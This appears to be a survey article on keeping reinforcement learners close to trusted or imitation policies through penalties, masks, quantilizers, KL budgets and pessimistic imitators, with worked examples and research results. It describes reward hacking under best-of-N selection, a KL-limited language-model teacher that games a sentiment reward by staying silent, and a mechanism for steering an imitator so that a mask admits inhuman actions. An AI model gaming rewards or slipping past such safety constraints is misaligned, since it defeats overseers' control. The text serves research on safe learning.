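
If opening the hatch were a thousand times less likely under the imitation model, the penalty for always opening it would rise by only about 14 points. A heavier weight means that only a larger error can outweigh the penalty, but the learner has no measure of how large its errors are. A heavier weight also keeps the learner closer to common actions that are poor.

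TD3+BC penalizes the squared distance from the recorded action, which can't exceed 4 if each action is a single number between −1 and 1. If the recorded action has an average positive value, an action estimated at more than 2.6 times that average outweighs the largest possible penalty. Under GSBR's penalties in the tray example, the grip at 26 cm would beat the right handle if its value were estimated at 71. Small departures are a separate danger because they are penalized so little. If the tray tips over when the robot grips it at 45 cm, a penalty of 0.5 won't prevent the accident.

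Value errors can also grow through the training targets, while the penalty weight usually stays fixed. This argument applies less to CQL, which acts directly on the value estimates. When computed exactly, its penalty on an action missing from the data has no upper limit, though a neural network only approximates this.

Some experiments suggest that penalised learners still take actions outside the data. Lin and colleagues found that a policy trained with a distance penalty took 16.8 per cent of its actions outside the region that should hold 95 per cent of the imitation model's actions, compared with 6.8 per cent for imitation. In Fujimoto and Gu's comparison, an older method that penalised divergence from the behaviour policy scored below 7 on all three expert datasets, where plain imitation scored between 56 and 112. TD3+BC scored above 100 on all three, so not all distance penalties fail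 this way.

Chae and colleagues tested for hidden overestimates of action values by sampling up to 50 actions from a trained policy and taking the one with the highest estimated value. The method with only a distance penalty performed much worse as the number of sampled actions grew, which suggests that its policy still produced actions whose estimated values were far too high. Their own method, which also lowers the estimated values of actions below a density threshold, maintained its performance.

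Lin and colleagues then trained a policy purely by imitation, with no trade-off between value and distance during training, and used best-of-N to choose among its actions. On 30 offline tasks, with one standard way of learning values, average success was 68 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for a policy that had learned from the value estimates. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, where the learners could practise, best-of-N was among the weakest methods. The two studies used different tasks and competing methods, but the contrast fits the defenders' argument that leaving the support is more useful to a learner that can discover its mistakes.

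## The case that an imitation model is not a safe standard

A learner can discover through practice that it has overestimated an action's reward, but not that the reward itself is wrong. Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 points per parcel and loses nothing when it knocks someone over. The fastest route may run through a crowded playground, and the robot's value estimate for that route can be accurate. More records or a more cautious value function wouldn't remove the danger.

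A trusted person would hardly ever take that route, so limiting the learner to what such a person does could prevent harm that the reward leaves out. For this purpose, the imitation model's probabilities have to stand in for the person's judgement. That is a stricter requirement than when the worry is value errors, where the model only has to pick out actions with enough data behind them.

### Sampling from the top of a trusted policy

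Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out how much protection a trusted policy can give. Her proposal, the quantilizer, ranks actions by estimated value and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the trusted policy's probability. It then picks one of these at random, weighted by the trusted policy's probabilities.

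In the earlier example, the trusted policy takes actions A, B, C and D with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.03, and their estimated values are 5, 6, 8 and 12. With q = 0.2, the quantilizer keeps D and C, whose probabilities add up to 0.20. It takes D 15 per cent of the time and C 85 per cent.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. If h(a) is the harm an action does, β the trusted policy and π the quantilizer, then:

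Σ π(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ β(a) h(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the trusted policy's. This limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful, as long as harm is never negative. Suppose that, unknown to anyone, D does 100 points of harm and the other actions do none. The trusted policy then does 3 points on average and the quantilizer 15, five times as much. A learner that always took D would do 100. According to MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep to such a limit.

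The limit is only as good as the imitation policy it is based on. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where trusted policies come from, and warns that q can be adjusted in a way that seems to improve performance but raises the risk, until the method fails, possibly suddenly. According to *When to use quantilization*, a forum post, a quantilizer beats plain imitation only if some fairly common actions are much better than the average one. The post also assumes that people who write a reward remember to penalise the mistakes they often make themselves. This assumption fails if a designer habitually speeds and forgets to penalise speeding.

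### The same limit for a mask

A mask has a similar guarantee for a single step. Suppose it permits only actions that the trusted policy takes with probability at least ε, and the learner always takes one of them, a. Then:

h(a) = β(a) h(a) / β(a) ≤ (1/ε) × Σ β(a′) h(a′)

A permitted action's expected harm is at most 1/ε times that of the trusted policy. Action C has probability 0.17, so its expected harm is at most about 6 times the trusted policy's.

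A relative threshold gives a weaker limit. With m actions, the most likely one has a probability of at least 1/m, so every permitted action has a probability above τ/m and the factor is below m/τ. For 25 dose combinations and τ = 0.3, this limit is about 83. The factor can come close to it. If doctors use 24 combinations equally often and the last one just over 0.3 times as often, the factor for the last one is about 81. For a language model that chooses among 32,000 tokens, with the same τ, the factor can reach about 107,000. The relative rule keeps treatments available when doctors disagree, but its limit on harm is loosest in those states.

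A quantilizer can score more points than an absolute mask under the same limit on harm. Keeping the factor at 5 requires a mask with ε = 0.2, which allows only A and B. The learner then picks B and scores 6. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 has an expected score of 8.6. Its average is still about 7 if D is worth 1, but it does worse than the mask if D is worth −50.

Best-of-N selection fits the same pattern. The chance that an action appears among the N draws is at most N times its probability under the imitation model, so expected harm is at most N times that model's.

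*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found this kind of problem in robot policies that score candidate actions for safety and task success. As the number of candidates, N, grew, selection increasingly favoured those whose scores were too optimistic. This happened even though every candidate came from the robot's own base policy. The paper tested a remedy at N = 75, spreading the choice over several high-scoring candidates, as *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) does for text. At good settings, the robot completed its task safely about 8 to 9 percentage points more often than under the unsteered policy, whose rate was 43.8 per cent. Spreading the choice very evenly lost most of the gain.

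### How small departures multiply

The limits above cover one decision. Suppose that in each of ten states the most likely action has probability 0.70, and the learner takes another with probability just over 0.21. The ratio is just above 0.3, so every step passes a mask with τ = 0.3. But the trusted policy would produce that sequence with probability of about 0.21¹⁰, or once in 6 million runs. It would produce the sequence of most likely actions about once in 35 runs (0.70¹⁰), which is about 170,000 times as often. If the learner's sequence ends in disaster, the masked learner may cause that disaster on every run, even though the trusted policy would cause it only about once in 6 million.

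A doctor might raise a dose on three days in ten, so a single increase is unremarkable, but ten in a row could be fatal. How well the mask prevents this depends on what the state includes. If it includes the current dose, a good imitation model will give a further increase a low probability once the dose is high, and the mask will block it. If the harm builds up in something the state omits, no single step will look unusual, and the mask will allow them all.

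Quantilizers have the same problem when they choose step by step. With q = 0.1 at each of ten steps, the factor can reach 10 billion. Keeping it to 10 over the whole sequence would require a q of about 0.79 at each step. A mask with the same guarantee would permit only actions that the trusted policy takes at least 79 per cent of the time, which is close to plain imitation. According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in some situations, including repeated games.

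A KL budget avoids part of this problem by limiting the total KL divergence over a whole run, averaged over the learner's own runs. Always following the ten-step sequence gives a divergence of ln(6 million), or about 15.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so a budget of 10 nats rules that out. But because the budget limits only the average, the learner could still follow the sequence in about 68 per cent of runs if it imitated the trusted policy in the others. Even a budget of 1 nat would allow the sequence in about 8 per cent of runs.

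### The imitator is not the person

These calculations all use the trusted policy's true probabilities, but in practice the learner has only a model of the trusted person. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to such a model does very little to guarantee that the learner stays close to the person.

Unlike ordinary distance, KL divergence can be small from person to imitator and from learner to imitator, yet large from learner to person. Suppose a person never opens the hatch, and the imitator gives opening it a probability of 0.005. The divergence from person to imitator is only about 0.005 nats, and a learner that copies the imitator exactly has a divergence of zero from it. But the divergence from learner to person is infinite, because the learner sometimes does something that the person never does.

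Training makes this gap likely. The cross-entropy loss rises sharply when an imitator gives a low probability to something people do, but hardly at all when it gives a small probability to something they never do. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) studies what is needed to control the divergence in the other direction, from learner to teacher. It finds that learners that get full feedback on the teacher's policy have a statistical advantage over those that see only its actions. Records of human behaviour usually contain only actions, so an imitator trained on them lacks this advantage.

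### Why a new situation loosens the constraint

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the person's behaviour. Each explanation is a program that predicts the next action from everything that has happened so far. The imitator gives a program of length n bits an initial weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so that shorter programs count for more, and updates the weights as it observes the person's actions. This is Solomonoff induction, a standard theoretical model of prediction that no computer can run exactly.

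The theorem says that once something happens that has never happened before, some policy can get as close as one likes to the highest expected reward at a small total cost in KL divergence from the imitator. In bits, the cost is at most

Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)

K stands for the length of the shortest program that specifies something. U is the reward the learner maximises, E the new event, and vξ a number that fixes how much reward the policy aims for. The constant d covers some general-purpose code, such as a search procedure. The proof goes like this:

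1. Take any program that predicts the person's actions.
2. Write a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens, and from then on predicts whatever a search finds will earn a high reward.
3. The twin needs at most Δ extra bits, so its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
4. Because E has never happened, the two programs have made identical predictions about every action so far. No amount of past data can separate them.
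5. When E happens, the twins together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight, so the imitator gives any sequence of reward-seeking actions at least that fraction of the probability the search gives it.

If Δ were 20 bits, the imitator would assign the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least one in a million. Switching to it permanently would use at most 13.9 nats of the learner's budget, whether the run lasted a hundred steps or a billion. The learner can also imitate until E occurs and save its whole budget for that moment.

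The result holds even if the person would never behave that way, and the amount of training data doesn't appear in the formula. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already happened, so the next new one takes longer to describe. This helps very little. Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For instance, reaching step number 10¹⁰⁰ for the first time is a new event with a very short description.

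Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence does worse. Even if the imitator is perfect, the only actions that become more likely under that limit are ones that maximise the reward. A KL limit with a perfect imitator at least rules out actions to which the imitator assigns zero probability.

The theorem shows that some policy achieves high reward with a small KL divergence from the imitator, but not that training would find it. The result is worrying only if near-maximal reward means bad behaviour, a premise Cohen and colleagues take from other work. Nobody knows Δ for a realistic imitator. If describing the event and the search took 1,000 bits, the theorem would guarantee only that the divergence is at most about 690 nats, and a limit of 20 nats might still rule the policy out.

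### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Their experiment tests part of the argument on a language model. Mixtral 8x7B, a model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's side of a conversation, and a learner wrote the teacher's side. A sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the learner received that score as its reward. Mixtral was also the imitator, and the learner could depart from it by only a fixed number of nats per conversation.

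Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual method, a fixed KL penalty on every token. They couldn't find a weight that worked, because either the learner found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty, or the penalty stopped it from learning at all. So they designed the network so that it can't exceed its KL budget. They trained three learners with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

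With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. These tended to draw empty replies, which the classifier scored as neutral, worth 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, to fit more replies into the conversation's 256 tokens. It used most of its 20 nats on the first few messages. After that, the imitator gave silence a high probability, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining nats. With 10 nats, the teacher partly made the same switch.

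GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of transcripts without knowing the reward:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats v. Mixtral | 11% v. 89% | 4% v. 96% |
| 10 nats v. Mixtral | 15% v. 85% | 29% v. 71% |
| 20 nats v. 10 nats | 18% v. 82% | 14% v. 86% |

Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversations but kept the same total divergence budget, which halved the average divergence per token. The share of empty messages still stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. The researchers advise developers to monitor the total divergence.

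A budget of 10 nats lets a learner always do something that the imitator would do once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student's remarks with repeated silence, and infer that the learner's behaviour was further from people's than from the model's. This is a guess about the training data, which they didn't search. Web text includes blank worksheets and templates, so Mixtral may have correctly estimated how often empty turns occur in text. The problem would then be the text it imitated, and the model would be no safer as a standard.

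The experiment used one imitator, one reward and six usable learners, and the harm it showed was a teacher being rude. It confirms that a learner can adopt a simple pattern that people would rarely follow while departing little from the imitator. The theorem requires high-reward strategies to be simple in general, and the experiment doesn't test this, because silence would be simple whatever the reward was. In the conference version, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) still described existing systems as too weak to show the predicted failure precisely.

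### From a budget to a mask

Cohen and colleagues didn't study masks, so we can only infer how far their argument applies to them. A mask is stricter than a budget about a single unlikely step. Suppose the imitator gives an empty first message a probability of 1 per cent and its likeliest opening 30 per cent. Always sending the empty message uses 4.6 nats, which is within even the smaller budget. But the empty message is only about 0.03 times as likely as the likeliest opening, so a mask with a threshold of 0.3 forbids it and the agent can't start by staying silent. A mask also obstructs the twins in the proof. If only the twins predict some action, and they hold a millionth of the weight, that action fails any ordinary threshold.

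But a mask does not limit how improbable the whole sequence becomes. A token at a ratio of 0.3 has a log-probability 1.2 nats below that of the likeliest token, so over 100 tokens a masked learner's total can fall about 120 nats below what it would get by always taking the likeliest token, which is six times the larger budget in the experiment.

The learner may also be able to change the imitator's predictions. Suppose the twins start with a millionth of the weight, and the reward-seeking plan begins with steps that an ordinary person would take 30 per cent of the time. The mask permits each step if no alternative is more than about three times as likely. Each step also multiplies the odds in favour of the twins by 1/0.3, because they gave it probability 1. After twelve such steps, the imitator's odds that the person is a reward-seeker are nearly two to one. The imitator will then give a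 high probability to an action that no person would take, and the mask will permit it.

This failure requires an imitator that treats the learner's own actions as evidence about the person, as a language model does when it continues text it has already written. Many imitation models in offline learning use only the current state, so they cannot fail this way. But they can still wrongly rate a harmful action as plausible. The mask then permits that action, and a learner with a flawed reward may learn to choose it.

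*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) describes the same weakness in hard filters that use a learned safety score. It defines safety hacking as choosing an output that passes the learned filter but violates the real constraint. In its analysis, the risk depends on how often the reference policy produces such outputs and how highly the learned reward scores them. Both factors also apply to a mask based on an imitation model, although it is a different kind of filter.

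### Taking the lowest plausible probability

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The pessimistic imitator keeps several models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to act.

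Suppose three models of the robot's operator are all still plausible:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Wait | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Open the hatch | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 0.30 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the models' predictions, so a learner that always opens the hatch diverges from it by 3.4 nats. The learner's divergence from the pessimistic imitator is infinite, because two of the models give opening the hatch zero probability.

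Cohen and colleagues describe the change from ordinary to pessimistic imitation as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". If the person's true policy is among the plausible models, the lowest probability that any of them gives an action can't be higher than the true one. Any learner within a given KL budget of the pessimistic imitator is then also within that budget of the person, a guarantee that ordinary imitation lacks.

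The idea also suggests a safer mask, which would permit an action only if every plausible model gives it a probability of at least ε. If one of the models is right, the person takes each permitted action with at least that probability, so the 1/ε limit on harm holds relative to the person, though still only for one step.

The method has its own threshold, α. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the total weight of all the models that are at least as likely. The true policy stays in the plausible set throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight. For that probability to be high, α has to be far below w. Nobody knows w, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say they can't offer general guidance on estimating it. They also assume that one of the models is exactly right, and concede that this will often be unrealistic when the models are of a human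 being.

Their proof that requests for help become rare is loose as well. The sum, over all time, of the cube of the probability of asking is at most

number of actions × (24/w + 12) / α³

In a toy problem, the imitator had to learn how a travel agent picks restaurants for three fussy clients. It had 531,441 candidate models, 17 actions and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. If the models start with equal weights, the formula gives about 2 × 10⁵⁰ queries for a run of only 32,768 steps. The imitator actually made about 487 queries, or one in 1.5 per cent of steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

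The method is intractable when every program is a candidate model, and in 2024 Cohen and colleagues had no way to test it on a language model. They thought a handful of separately trained models might be a start, but were reluctant to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, unless someone could show that the models cover every relevant possibility. They also acknowledged that keeping a system from doing anything radically inhuman could limit what a superhuman system achieves, and claimed only a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

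Lost performance was the main complaint in a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. One commenter wrote that the plan works until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another replied that if people can extrapolate from past rewards to new situations, they can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too, but conceded that normal behaviour isn't always safe. The response was that rewards generalise further, because people can confidently reward a won chess game or a cure for malaria without recognising the steps that led there. A pessimistic imitator would block such steps along with the dangerous ones, since both are things the person might never do.

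### Cheaper relatives

Consensus sampling is the closest practical relative so far. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, start with k models, of which they assume at least s are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

average of the s lowest probabilities / average of all k probabilities

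If it rejects R outputs in a row, it gives no answer. With three models and s = 2, an output to which the models assign probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.0001 has a 75 per cent chance of acceptance. If a single rogue model assigns an output a probability of 0.5 and the other two each assign it 0.00001, the chance is about 1 in 17,000.

The probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. The algorithm sometimes gives no answer, and this happens more often when the models agree less. If their overlap, the sum of the numerator over all possible outputs, is 0.1, the algorithm gives no answer 35 per cent of the time with R = 10 and 0.5 per cent of the time with R = 50. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. They tested the method on artificial distributions and image generation.

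Agreement among imitation models is also weaker evidence that an action is safe if the models share the same mistakes, as models that learned from the same text may. Kalai and colleagues note that some jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training, work on many models at once. A learner that searches for harmful actions every imitator accepts would be looking for a similar shared flaw.

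Two variants remove the refusal, the point at which a person would step in. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) changes the sampling so that it always returns a response eventually. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) includes an ensemble that takes the lowest probability any model assigns to each text and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. In the robot example, rescaling would leave the hatch at zero but raise the probability of delivering from 0.50 to 0.71. That is higher than under any of the three models, so the guarantee relative to the person no longer holds.

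Other researchers drop the imitation model but still have the agent ask for help. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent can approach a mentor's performance while asking less and less often, even if some mistakes are permanent. The agent asks when a state is far from anything it knows, so the proof needs a meaningful distance between states, as counting records does. The guarantee also weakens quickly as states take more numbers to describe. Going by the exponent in the bound, halving the average shortfall from the mentor's performance takes about 64 times as many steps if two numbers describe a state, and about 4 million times as many if ten do.

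Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, address the new events that the 2024 theorem relies on. Their agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step, but its model of the world allows for rewards as low as a large negative number, −L. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and, as far as it knows, a great deal to lose. Whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. They proved that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor, and that a mentor will always be the first to bring about any sufficiently simple new kind of event. The agent is theoretical, and no computer can run it.

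*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to the reward instead of the imitator. The method scores N responses, subtracts a penalty where the reward model's uncertainty is high, and picks the response with the highest result. This is much easier to run, but it needs a reward model whose uncertainty is high when its scores are wrong. The playground route would avoid the penalty because the robot's reward for it is certain.

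## How good are the strategies a mask excludes?

Plain imitation can't be expected to do better than the people it copies, except by averaging out their mistakes. A mask is less restrictive because it is applied to each action separately, so the learner may combine one person's action in one state with another person's in the next.

### Joining the best parts of different demonstrations

Suppose two couriers carry samples from a depot to a hospital over the same bridge, and each made half of the recorded trips. The first knows a quick way to the bridge, and the second knows a quick way from the bridge to the hospital.

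| | Depot to bridge | Bridge to hospital | Whole trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier 1 | 10 min | 30 min | 40 min |
| Courier 2 | 25 min | 12 min | 37 min |
| Imitation model, on average | 17.5 min | 21 min | 38.5 min |
| Learner with a mask | 10 min | 12 min | 22 min |

At both the depot and the bridge, each of the two roads has probability 0.5. All the ratios are therefore 1, and the mask permits every road at any relative threshold below 1. The value function can then combine parts of different trips. If each minute costs one point and there is no discounting, the best road from the bridge has a value of −12. The target for courier 1's road out of the depot is therefore −10 − 12 = −22, although courier 1 never made a trip as short as 22 minutes.

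Researchers call this stitching. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classifies Fujimoto and colleagues' method as stitching implicitly, through its training targets.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that copying whole runs works less well because it may miss a good combination of steps that no single run contains. A Decision Transformer, for example, learns to reproduce recorded sequences that reached a requested score, and may fail to combine parts of different sequences. In *QHyer* (2026), a value-based learner combined such parts to reach the goal in a simulated maze, using recordings from policies that had covered different regions.

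The advantage grows with the number of steps. With ten junctions and two equally common roads at each, only one recorded trip in 1,024 would take the best road every time, but a few dozen trips would normally include the best road at each junction at least once. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) similarly argues that a dataset of practical size is unlikely to contain a complete optimal factory schedule, but may well contain a good start to one schedule and a good finish to another.

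Stitching with a mask requires the recorded runs to pass through the same state, or through states similar enough for the value function to connect them. Each good part also has to be common enough where it occurs to pass the threshold. If only one trip in ten used the quick road to the bridge, its ratio would be 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, and a threshold of 0.3 would exclude it. The learner would then need 25 + 12 = 37 minutes, no better than courier 2.

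### When learning from rewards beats cloning

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, worked out when a value function is worth the trouble. Their analysis covers tasks in which the total reward of a run is at most 1, such as succeeding or failing once. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they bound how far each method falls short of the best policy:

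cloning: (C − 1)H/2 + SH/N

cautious offline learning: √(CSH/N) + CSH/N

S is the number of states, N is the number of records and H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective length of the task. C is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the pair occurs under the best policy to how often it occurs in the data. C equals 1 when the best policy produced the data.

More records shrink every term except the first term in the limit for cloning. With H = 100 and C = 1.01, that term is 0.5, or half the highest possible score. These are upper limits on the shortfall, so a cloned policy may do much better. If the data come from a perfect expert and C is exactly 1, no method can guarantee a shortfall below about SH/N, and cloning comes close to that.

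The harm from excluding a good action also depends on the structure of the task. Kumar and colleagues call a state critical if only a few actions there are good enough. A robot crossing a wide hall can take many directions, but in a narrow doorway it has to take the right one. Where critical states are rare, rewards help a learner find actions that are good enough everywhere else, while an imitator uses its data to copy choices that hardly matter. By the same reasoning, a mask that excludes one good direction across the hall does little harm, but one that excludes the only good action at the doorway can make the whole run fail.

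Their experiments compared cloning with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which has no mask. The noisy data came from a scripted expert that sometimes failed. Each dataset was the same size, and the table gives success rates on simulated robot-arm tasks:

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
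| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The scores in the middle column depend on careful tuning, which used only recorded data. Without that tuning, CQL scored 22.8, 20.0 and 12.3 per cent, about the same as cloning or worse. On a large maze with expert data, cloning succeeded 4.8 per cent of the time, while tuned CQL never succeeded.

A mask would probably keep part of the benefit of noisy data. Noise pushes the expert off its usual path, so the data include examples of how it recovers. The mask allows these recoveries because they are the expert's most likely actions in those states. But noise also occasionally produces actions better than the expert's own, and a mask excludes them if the expert is otherwise consistent, as probably happened in the Atari test.

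Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2024) later compared CQL, cloning and Decision Transformers in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* and found a different pattern. Cloning and Decision Transformers were preferable to CQL on longer tasks and on data from human demonstrators. So stitching is possible in principle on long tasks, but a learner may not manage it. *ASTRO* (2025) reports the first substantial gains from a stitching method on the OGBench robot tasks, achieved by generating connecting runs that the behaviour policy didn't produce.

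### Move 37

Recombining familiar actions can't help if the best action is itself unfamiliar. The best-known example is the 37th move that the program AlphaGo played in the second game of its March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles at the board game Go. AlphaGo won the match by four games to one. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that commentators first took the move for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* gives the move "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used". This was the program's estimate of how likely a human expert was to play there, so the figure depends on how accurate the program's imitation model was.

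That model learned from 30 million expert moves until it could predict the human move 57 per cent of the time, according to Google's *AlphaGo*. AlphaGo used it to decide which moves to examine first. At each step of its search, it followed the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result so far from searching the move, and P is the move's probability under the imitation model. N is the number of searches made from the position, n is the number of those that tried the move, and c is a constant. A low P delays the search of a move, but an untried move's bonus keeps growing as N rises.

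Suppose c is 5, results run from −1 to 1, and a move with a P of 0.0001 is untried. The likeliest move has a P of 0.3, has taken nearly all the searches so far, and has an estimated value 0.1 higher. The untried move then gets its first try after about 46,000 searches. If the results are good, its Q rises and the search returns to it. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, a personal blog post, argues that Move 37's high value must have come from the value network, which learned from self-play, and raises the possibility that the search might never have sampled it.

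The relative threshold Fujimoto and colleagues used on Atari, τ = 0.3, would have ruled out move 37. A Go board has 361 points, so the likeliest move must have a probability of at least about 1/361. Move 37's probability was therefore at most about 0.036 times that of the likeliest move. If the likeliest move had a probability of 0.3, τ would have had to be below 0.00033 to allow move 37, about 900 times smaller than the Atari value.

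Lee won the fourth game with a move that Google DeepMind also rates at 1 in 10,000. A mask with a threshold of 0.3 would have excluded that move too, even though a human expert chose it. But both moves are famous because they worked, and nobody keeps a record of equally unlikely moves that lost games. We also don't know whether AlphaGo would have lost the second game if it had played a more ordinary move.

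AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version that started from random play and used no human games, gives broader evidence. After three days of training, it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0, partly because it had a better network and search. AlphaGo Master is a fairer opponent because it had a similar design but started from human games. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against it. AlphaGo Zero's developers also trained a network of the same design to imitate professionals. That network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught one did, but the self-taught player became stronger within a day.

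None of the programs in these matches used a mask. Master's training started from human games but could depart from them. The results show that much stronger play was possible than human experts had found, but they don't show how much of that improvement a masked program could have achieved by combining human moves in new ways.

The successors to these programs have moved beyond games. Hassabis lists AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, shogi and Go, AlphaProof, which proves formal mathematical statements, and AlphaEvolve, which found a new way to multiply matrices. In each case a computer can check an unfamiliar idea by playing out the game, verifying the proof or running the code.

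### Diplomacy and the value of being understood

In Diplomacy, unlike in Go, a move that other players don't understand can hurt the player who makes it. Seven players compete for control of Europe, write their orders in secret and carry them out simultaneously. A unit can support another player's attack, and players who never cooperate rarely win. A turn has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, so a program can't examine them all.

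SearchBot, which researchers at Facebook AI built in 2020 to play Diplomacy without negotiation, used a kind of mask. An imitation model trained on human games proposed a short list of likely orders for each player. SearchBot then simulated play using only the listed orders, repeatedly shifting each player towards those that would have done better against the other players. It ranked in the top 2 per cent of players on a popular Diplomacy website, which shows that searching only among likely human actions can produce a strong player.

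Its successor DORA (2021) could add orders from outside the list by testing further candidates against the other players' current strategies and keeping those that did better. Trained without human data, it reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of the game. In the seven-player game, though, its strategy was incompatible with those of agents trained on human games. Players who learn only from one another can settle on conventions about whom to support and when that are of little use among people with different expectations.

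Diplodocus (2022), an agent for the board game Diplomacy, combined self-play with a KL penalty for departing from human play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of it scored higher on average than every person who played more than two games. Cicero, published the same year, added negotiation in ordinary language and scored more than twice the human average over 40 online games.

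In Diplomacy, a familiar action is valuable partly because it is familiar. An otherwise excellent order might be useless if it is so unusual that an ally doesn't understand it. A mask therefore sacrifices less performance in Diplomacy than in Go, although results from Diplodocus suggest that a penalty can keep play familiar enough for allies to understand without forbidding every unusual order.

### Can language models go beyond their base model?

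A similar dispute concerns language models that learn from automatically checked answers, usually in mathematics or programming. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches the base model (the model before this training) new solutions or makes it produce its existing ones more often.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while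 pass@256 fell.

Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest problems it solved on an easier benchmark, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. Training on a stronger model's worked solutions, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve.

Supporters of reinforcement learning pointed to ProRL, a method that trains for longer. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes evidence that ProRL extended what a model could solve on puzzles where the base model did badly. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, compared one ProRL model with its base, using thousands of attempts per question on many of the tests. The trained model solved 48 questions that the base never did, but failed to solve 175 that the base did. Some questions that a model solves only once in several thousand attempts would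 count as gains or losses by chance, but chance alone wouldn't produce more than three times as many losses as gains.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple reason for the limit. The usual algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none scores above the average, and the model learns nothing from the reward. A solution with the 1-in-10,000 probability of move 37 would appear in a group of eight attempts only 0.08 per cent of the time. Across five models, ordinary training lowered average pass@256 to 0.5 points below the base models' score. Adding a few worked solutions to problems at the edge of each model's ability raised it to 9.8 points above the base.

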